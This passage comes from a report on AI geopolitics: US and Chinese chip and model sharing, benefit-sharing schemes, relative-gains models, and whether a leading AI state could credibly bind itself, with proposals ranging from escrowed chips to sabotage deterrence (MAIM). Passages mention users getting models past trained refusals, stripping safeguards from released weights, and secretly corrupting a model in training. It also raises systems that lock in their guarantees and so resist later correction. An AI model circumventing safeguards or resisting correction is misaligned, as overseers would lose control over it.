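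Selling China the H200 while restricting what China can rent is consistent if Washington is willing to sell an older chip, in quantities Washington can count, but wants to keep the newest ones out of China's reach. Chinese planners can hardly treat this as a promise to share, since American chip policy loosened and then tightened within a single year.

### Chinese models, training and a new organisation

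China's most valuable offer comes from its companies, which publish the weights of strong models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, for anyone to download. Publishing the weights wins the companies users abroad and suits the Chinese government, which wants to lead international cooperation on AI. The models also help foreign armies, including Russia's.

Press reports have suggested that Beijing may curb foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such a curb would affect only future versions.

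The Chinese government mostly offers training and partnerships. In 2024 it promised ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that China's planning agency released an action plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open technology and security. The agency also published examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries.

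At the same conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and wants to host in Shanghai. Members may gain a forum to request training, chips and models, but China does not appear to have offered anyone a vote on what Chinese companies build.

The United States is building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. A country could take part in both groups, though American export packages exclude Chinese partners.

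### What a recipient can lose

Sales, aid, access and control leave a recipient with different things if the supplier changes its mind.

| What the supplier offers | Example | What the recipient can lose | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | chips for Qatar's QAI | later deliveries, repairs, permission to use the chips | the chips themselves |
| Aid | Chinese training courses | next year's courses or money | skills people have learned |
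| Access to a hosted model | a chatbot on an American company's servers | the whole service, possibly within minutes | work already done with it |
| Published weights | Qwen, DeepSeek | newer versions | a working copy |
| Control | a vote in a joint laboratory (proposed only) | its influence, if the host ignores the vote | whatever it can take home |

Suppliers sometimes cut off or restrict what they provide. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, a partner in the middle of a war, for about a week to put pressure on its government. It also suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. In the same year China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets during a trade dispute. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the summit briefing by Tanner and colleagues, wrote in July 2026 that a Trump administration embargo on Anthropic's latest models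 "scorches its hopes to export American AI."

A state can also permit the use of chips without saying for how long. Under American guidance from May 2026 on chips for companies with Chinese parents, "bona fide" data centre operators need not stop using chips they already have "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The guidance does not define "bona fide". An operator could follow every known rule and still not know whether it may use its chips next year.

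### Proposals to share more

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as an effort to speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. They group the options by what a country receives. It could get the *resources* to build AI, such as chips, data and trained staff. It could get *access* to finished systems, through cheaper subscriptions or published models. Or it could get part of the *money* made from AI, through foreign aid, a global fund or shares in AI companies.

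Money can go to whatever a country needs most, while chips are of little use without reliable electricity. But receiving money doesn't give a country the skills to build AI, so it may stay dependent on the giver. Dennis and colleagues mention an existing mix of these options in health, where donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries through an international alliance.

In a joint frontier project, states would share control as well as benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", in which states would pool money to develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. More speculatively, the collaborative could give governments a legitimate way to get powerful AI without racing for it.

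Proposals for a joint AI project differ most on whether rivals would be members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project by the United States, its allies and their companies, and offers access to chips as the incentive to join. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase, so China might see the early phases as an alliance against it.

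Other designs would ban large training runs everywhere except in one international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, including one that would restrict runs above 10²³ operations to the laboratory and another that would set the threshold at 10²⁴. The host country could seize the laboratory in a crisis, just as host countries could have seized the nuclear plants proposed in the Baruch Plan.

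Under the Windfall Clause, which Dennis and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper, AI companies rather than states would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year, and companies owed a fifth of any profits above it, a company with annual profits of $1.5 trillion would give away $60 billion.

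The promise costs a company little when it is made, because the company will probably never earn enough to trigger it. But the more the company earns, the stronger its incentive to escape the promise. OpenAI began with a similar limit on what its investors could earn, but dropped it when it restructured in October 2025. A legally binding clause would be harder to drop, but it would not stop the company's government from taxing the money first or forbidding payments to a rival state.

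### Reasons to share

Sharing AI can persuade countries to join safety rules. A country with no leading AI companies may see such rules as a way to keep it behind, and access to chips or models gives it a reason to sign. Belfield proposes allowing advanced chips only into countries whose regulation has passed an international check. There is demand for such a bargain. Tanner and colleagues report that, in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. But the bargain weakens if either China or the United States offers similar technology without the conditions.

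Sharing might also persuade a rival not to race. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and gives up 5 to race, so racing is worth 15 on average. If the leader promises it 25 for staying out, the rival should accept if it thinks the leader is at least 60 percent likely to keep the promise. At 50 percent, the offer is worth only 12.5, so the rival races.

What the leader offers matters too. If it hands over chips or models that raise the rival's chance of winning to 35 percent, racing becomes worth 30 for the rival, which is more than even a guaranteed payment of 25. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and draws the weaker side into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

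A more ordinary motive is to win markets, since customers who build their hospitals and ministries around one country's AI will find it expensive to switch. It is easy to believe because it serves the supplier, and it probably explains most of what the two governments offer today. But it gives them little reason to help countries that cannot pay.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that people in every country have a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors build on knowledge created by people all over the world. It describes a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for over a century, while women and babies died in births that the forceps could have made safer.

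Their claim concerns benefits and does not by itself give anyone a vote on how companies develop AI. They also concede that their argument from human rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. That argument supports sending medical AI to a poor country much more strongly than sending chips to a great power.

### The relative-gains argument

A deal can make both sides richer and still look bad to one of them, if the other gains more and could turn the difference into military power. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

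*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

In this model, a deal is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to a state, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is how much it minds the gap between them. Suppose the United States would gain 4 from sharing an AI system and China would gain 10. If *k* is 0, the deal is worth 4 to Washington. If *k* is 1, it is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so Washington refuses even though it would gain from the deal. Washington refuses whenever *k* exceeds two-thirds.

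Payment can make the deal worthwhile to Washington even when *k* is 1. If China pays 2 for the system, the gains become 6 and 8, and the deal is worth 4 to Washington.

Whether Washington does better by sharing also depends on what China could get elsewhere. Suppose China could gain 9 by getting a similar system from another source. Refusing would then be worth −9 to Washington, which is worse than sharing at −2. If China could gain only 1 elsewhere, refusing would be worth −1, which is better than sharing. Much of the dispute over selling chips to China is about how good its alternative is. Supporters of sales think Chinese chips would soon replace the ones withheld, while opponents think this would take years.

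Critics doubt that *k*, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, is usually high. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains when a rival could use its gains to fight a war with acceptable losses. Nuclear weapons make a war between great powers so destructive that a somewhat richer rival is not much more dangerous, which is why the United States could trade with China for decades. The worry returns if AI might make such a war winnable, as some people expect the most advanced systems to do.

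### Dangerous uses and unreliable givers

A shared model can also harm people outside the rivalry. A criminal group might use it to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Dennis and colleagues note that nobody can restrict or recall some forms of a capability once they have spread widely. This risk is clearest with published weights, because a user can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved.

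Refusing to share a model doesn't remove the danger if similar models are already free to download. The extra risk from sharing comes from what the model can do that the free ones can't, so it is greatest for the most advanced models. Sharing models a year or two old would avoid much of that risk, though recipients might regard them as leftovers.

The other objection is that a later leader can stop paying. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the main American aid agency, founded in 1961. Voters rarely punish a government for breaking a promise to foreigners, and a promise to share AI profits with China would be especially easy to attack in an election.

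This objection applies more to annual payments, which a government must be willing to make every year, than to one-time gifts such as trained engineers, power lines or published software.

### Which forms of sharing escape the objections?

*Medical benefits* do well on most of these tests. A country can share a vaccine that AI helped to design without sharing the model, which might also help someone design a virus. The recipient's people become healthier and it gains very little military power, so *k* is low. The recipient could spend what it saves on hospitals on missiles, but the effect is small and slow. Cash is worse because a rival could spend it on weapons at once.

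However, sharing a vaccine does not reduce a rival's main fear. A Chinese general who worries that American AI might find China's submarines will worry just as much after the vaccine arrives. Medical sharing is worth doing because it saves lives, and it may build habits of cooperation, but it will not persuade a rival to restrain its weapons in return.

*Safety information* is more closely related to what causes the fear. Dennis and colleagues give a precedent from space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Each country benefits when the other is careful. Warnings about a new disease or a dangerous failure in an AI system could work the same way.

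*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risk of sharing safety research depends on the area, and in particular on whether the work would also advance dangerous capabilities. A method for making a model obey its operators could reduce the danger to everyone, but it would also make a military model more useful to the army that owns it.

*Hosted access* lets others use a model while the supplier keeps the weights. The supplier can watch for misuse, block certain requests and cut off users who break the rules. This makes hosted access safer than publishing the weights, although users can still train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers.

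A rival may not want access to another country's AI models, since every question its officials typed would pass through that country's servers. The companies also restrict access. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China and Russia from the countries where people could use their main models.

A small country that could never build a frontier model is still better off with access that the supplier can cut off than with none. It can protect itself by using both American and Chinese suppliers and keeping a downloaded model in reserve. At the UN meeting in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, which suggests that they already worry about losing access.

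The risk is larger for a great power. If China gave up its own AI programme in return for access to American AI, Washington could cut it off in a crisis, and China might need years to catch up. A sensible Chinese government would use the access and keep its programme running. Such sharing might improve relations, but it would not slow the AI race.

A supplier can make access harder to withdraw by putting chips in the recipient's territory, leaving a copy of the model with a third country, or depending on the recipient for something equally important, such as minerals. Each step gives the recipient more security by reducing the supplier's control, including its ability to stop misuse. Qatar's deal is a mild version of this compromise. If relations broke down, Qatar's own company would still hold up to 100,000 chips, while American companies could switch off the other 200,000.

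## Could a state far ahead in AI bind itself not to abuse its lead?

A country that supplies another's AI can cut off access, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on every other country indefinitely. Even if it promised not to abuse its lead, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Shulman and Armstrong (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how a race to build machines as capable as people would differ from the race for nuclear weapons. In a follow-up (2011), they argued that the main military danger would come if AI started to design better AI and research sped up enormously. They saw less danger in drones, because a state with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

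If research sped up 20 times, a rival six months behind would face weapons ten years more advanced than its own, measured at the old pace of research. Delays of at least six months are common. The first five nuclear powers, for example, first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many technological generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival.

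An agreement on AI would be worth more than one on nuclear weapons, but harder to enforce. If a country cheats on a nuclear treaty, other states can punish it once they find out, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore them.

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because Shulman and Armstrong think that keeping an AI monopoly could require far less money and kill far fewer people than keeping the nuclear one would have. They suggest that the winner of an AI race might use its systems to enforce safety rules and take later steps slowly, but they also mention permanent totalitarianism as a possible outcome.

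### Why rivals would doubt even a sincere promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others in advance that it would use a lead in AI well. A rival that expected the United States to use AI to threaten its survival, which they call "trampling," might attack before the lead was complete, even at some risk of nuclear war. They therefore think the United States would offer restraint for its own safety. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

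One obstacle is *power shift*: a cost large enough to bind a state today may look small once the state is much stronger. For example, a $1 trillion deposit is roughly a thirtieth of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about a three-hundredth of annual output.

The other is *type shift*. Voters replace leaders, and leaders' aims change, perhaps most of all when they gain a degree of power that nobody has held before. Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would accept. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if the leading state trampled it, and *p* the chance that a restrained leading state turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if

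*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks once *p* is above 20 percent. If the war would probably turn nuclear and the rival would lose 90, it waits unless *p* is above 90 percent. A rival that fears nuclear war may therefore hold back even if it hardly trusts the leading state. In the model, an attack would certainly stop the American project. If the attack might fail, the rival should accept an even higher risk of being trampled before attacking.

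### Why an aggressive state can imitate a restrained one

Any government can make a promise without giving anything up, so rivals look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use four kinds of cost set out by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, and only if it breaks its word | a public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
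| Sunk | now, whatever it does later | mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment | later, whatever it does | running a military base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible | now, but it recovers some of the cost if it does what it said | bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it fights the war it threatened |

The last three examples come from states that wanted to show they would fight. Showing restraint is harder. Suppose Washington would lose 20 if a rival launched a preventive war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. Washington can avoid the war by accepting a sunk cost. A restrained government would accept up to 20. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rivals as well. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a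 restrained one would, so the rival can't use it to tell them apart. Instalments fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what a government wants to do later. In this example, even an aggressive government would keep its promise if breaking it cost 50 or more, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

The penalty for breaking a public pledge is unlikely to be large enough to deter a state far ahead in AI. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need anything from them. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, since a country might prefer prospering among others to ruling them as a tyrant, but it probably wouldn't be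 enough. Reducible costs don't depend on voters or other governments punishing the state, but they would still have to be enormous.

### Removing the option itself

A foreclosure guarantee would make it difficult or impossible for a state to abuse its lead. The United States, for example, might build AI systems that could not design a weapon capable of disarming its rivals, or that would refuse to. If the guarantee held, it would not matter how much a president stood to gain from abusing the lead.

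Patell and Guest give reasons to doubt that anyone could build one soon. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as models become more capable in general, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users still regularly get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo that training.

Rivals would also have to verify the guarantee and rule out hidden data centres running systems without it. Even a safe system could help invent technology, such as a better sensor for finding submarines, that the armed forces could then use without AI.

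The guarantee would have to last through later models too, since a system that refused to help the state abuse its lead might still help build a successor that would. One answer is for each system to help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. But this would partly prevent developers from correcting a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

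Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments. One way might be a treaty enforced by a machine that no government could alter, but both sides would first have to trust the machine, which raises most of the same problems.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest also suggest measures that don't require major technical advances. They doubt any one of them would be enough, but think several together might be.

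*Diplomacy* is the easiest option. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but regular meetings give rivals fresh evidence about American aims, which helps a little with type shift, the risk that those aims change. Washington could also use the meetings to learn whether a rival was considering an attack.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty when it signed the UN Charter. But the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military contracts in a dispute over two much narrower limits, so Beijing would reasonably expect the Pentagon to have a sovereignty rule removed as soon as it got in the way.

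*Hardware limits* might use guarantee processors to stop chips from running systems with certain abilities, but a permitted system could still invent something useful for an attack.

Institutional checks could make it harder for one person to abuse America's lead in AI. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could tighten the rules for special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. At present the defence secretary can waive normal reporting, so only a few members and staff of the relevant committees hear about a programme. Patell and Guest would end such waivers for weapons that AI helped to develop.

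They would also strengthen Congress's control over war. A president who uses force without its approval must report to it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. Past administrations have argued that some air strikes did not count as hostilities or as war, and even when the limit applies, a president can do a lot in 60 days. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might not meet that definition, because it could be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

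Covert action is a larger gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts, but exceptions can keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Removing those exceptions would let more people object to a secret attack or leak the plan. But a new rule about AI superweapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that Washington expects to have some soon.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

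The more speculative measures would take some control away from the United States. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that the government should.

The United States could place valuable assets in *escrow* with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise not to abuse its lead. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Chips avoid this problem because the United States could leave them abroad permanently and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, and to prevent that, it would have to attack the host at the same time. But the host must be a country that the United States trusts with its chips and cannot intimidate, and a state with a decisive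 advantage could intimidate almost anyone.

*Active shields*, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, or rivals would worry about the rest. They would also need software to recognise an attack. The United States might fool this software into detecting an attack that had not happened, and a rival might stop it from detecting a real one.

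A location lock is simpler. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. A missile with this lock could not retaliate against that adversary either, so the United States would give up part of its nuclear deterrent.

With *automatic degradation*, an American first strike would trigger a penalty without anyone having to decide on it. For example, a switch could cut power to important American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar arrangement, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A switch would not need their cooperation, but a rival that could fake evidence of an American attack could use it to weaken American defences.

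### How much a rival's uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to make a believable promise not to abuse its lead if rivals were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them. They consider it more realistic that rivals would doubt both, which would make such a promise easier.

Their formula can show why. Suppose again that a rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled. The rival puts the chance that the American lead becomes decisive at 30 percent, and the chance that Washington would then abuse it at 40 percent. The combined risk is 12 percent, so the rival waits. If the rival were certain that the lead would be decisive, the risk would be 40 percent, and Washington would have to halve the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to prevent an attack. The promise may also only need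 to last until the rival catches up.

But this uncertainty might not last. If American models kept pulling ahead, the 30 percent would rise, and reassurance that had been enough would fail just when an attack was most tempting. An aggressive government would also want its rivals to stay calm until it was too late to act. A careful rival should therefore give most weight to measures that would bind even an aggressive government, most of which nobody can yet build.

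### Would nuclear weapons make the promise unnecessary?

Experts disagree about whether any lead in AI could be decisive against a nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks such a lead would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also takes the danger seriously and notes that a first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces could start and end a war within hours.

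A state would need to be very confident before trying this. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* > *I*

where π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *V* is the value of winning, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the attacker must be about 92 percent sure of success. If *D* is 10,000, it must be about 99 percent sure.

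Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI would give such certainty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they consider three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying the weapons, disabling the command system, and shooting down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works underwater, so navies mostly listen for them. But the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the defender could confuse it by playing submarine recordings underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

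AI may be better at finding the missile trucks that Russia and China use, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images. The defender's cheapest countermeasures are decoys and netting over the roads. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarine commanders carry sealed letters that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Missile defence is so difficult that an American system under discussion, which would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

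Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that much of this depends on the defender having time to respond. Lalwani says that very fast progress in AI "could really change the calculus". One side has also been unusually exposed at times. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, though never well enough to destroy them all at once.

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, Russia and China could rely on their own weapons to survive, and an American promise would matter much less. *Strategic Preemption* is bleaker about the race for AGI, concluding that waiting gives a state no protection, but it assumes the winner would dominate the loser completely. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and still can't force Moscow to give up what it cares about most.

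However, most countries have no nuclear weapons. A state with a large lead in AI might be unable to threaten Russia's survival but still able to coerce Brazil or Indonesia, and a promise made only to nuclear rivals would not protect them. Nuclear powers could also still go to war because one mistakenly feared a first strike.

### Sabotage, balance or not building it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on rivals' ability to stop the leading state. They think no great power would let another monopolize superintelligence, or risk losing control of it, without trying to disable the project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

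A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a model during training, openly hack a data centre's power or cooling, or bomb the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leading state could try to bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars.

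Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They recommend a clear understanding of how an attack might escalate, data centres far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

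Deterrence by sabotage has an advantage over a promise of restraint because it does not depend on the character of the leading state's government. But a rival must know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI research that runs without people as the main danger sign, and AI already does a growing share of the leading labs' research. If a rival acted too early, it would be attacking a commercial company over a threat that might never appear, but if it waited too long, the sabotage might fail.

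Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI projects may become much harder to hack or sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. The state with the best AI may also have the best cyber defences, so sabotage could stop working against the project its rivals fear most.

Governments could instead try to keep a *balance of capability*, so that no state gets far enough ahead to need to promise not to abuse its lead. Guarantee processors built into chips might enforce limits on the leading state, or that state might share its advances. Power would then shift in smaller steps, which makes peaceful bargains easier to keep, but with each new generation of models, the leading state would be tempted to stop sharing or accepting limits.

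*Not building superintelligence* would prevent the danger from arising. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement not to build it, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That is doubtful now that the companies closest to building superintelligence are developing it from the models they sell.

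Hendrycks and colleagues also object to a voluntary halt because armed forces want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that would be the signal to stop. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, relays an anecdote from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the armed forces might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. Most thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

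All these alternatives are difficult, but they would take effect while rivals could still respond to a breach. A promise of restraint has to hold after rivals have lost that ability, so it makes more sense as a supplement than as the main source of safety.

### If China were ahead

Patell and Guest write about the United States and leave other countries to later research. The same test applies to China, where the question is whether any measure would still bind an aggressive government once it had a decisive advantage.

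If China led, its growing power would make a promise of restraint just as hard to trust as any other state's, because the gains from dominance do not depend on who gets them. The risk that its leaders' aims will change might be harder to judge, because nobody outside the leadership knows who will follow Xi Jinping or what that person will want.

Chinese institutional checks would reassure foreigners less than American ones, because Xi could remove them alone and in secret. Beijing requires public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", which shows that it can put political principles into AI, but it could change those principles just as easily. A Chinese promise to respect sovereignty would not protect Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory.

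China has one credible way to limit its lead, which is to let its companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. But a government that wanted a decisive advantage would probably stop them from publishing the next generation.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China supports limits on AI because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. If so, its present support is weak evidence of how it would behave in the lead. The United States' position may be just as self-interested, since it wants to stay ahead and has strong reason to prefer voluntary promises to binding limits.

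China's nuclear policy is a partial test of whether it keeps its promises as it grows stronger. In 1964, just after testing its first bomb, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman note that its recent nuclear build-up has raised doubts about that policy. China has kept the promise so far, but it has not fought a major war in which breaking it might have seemed worthwhile.
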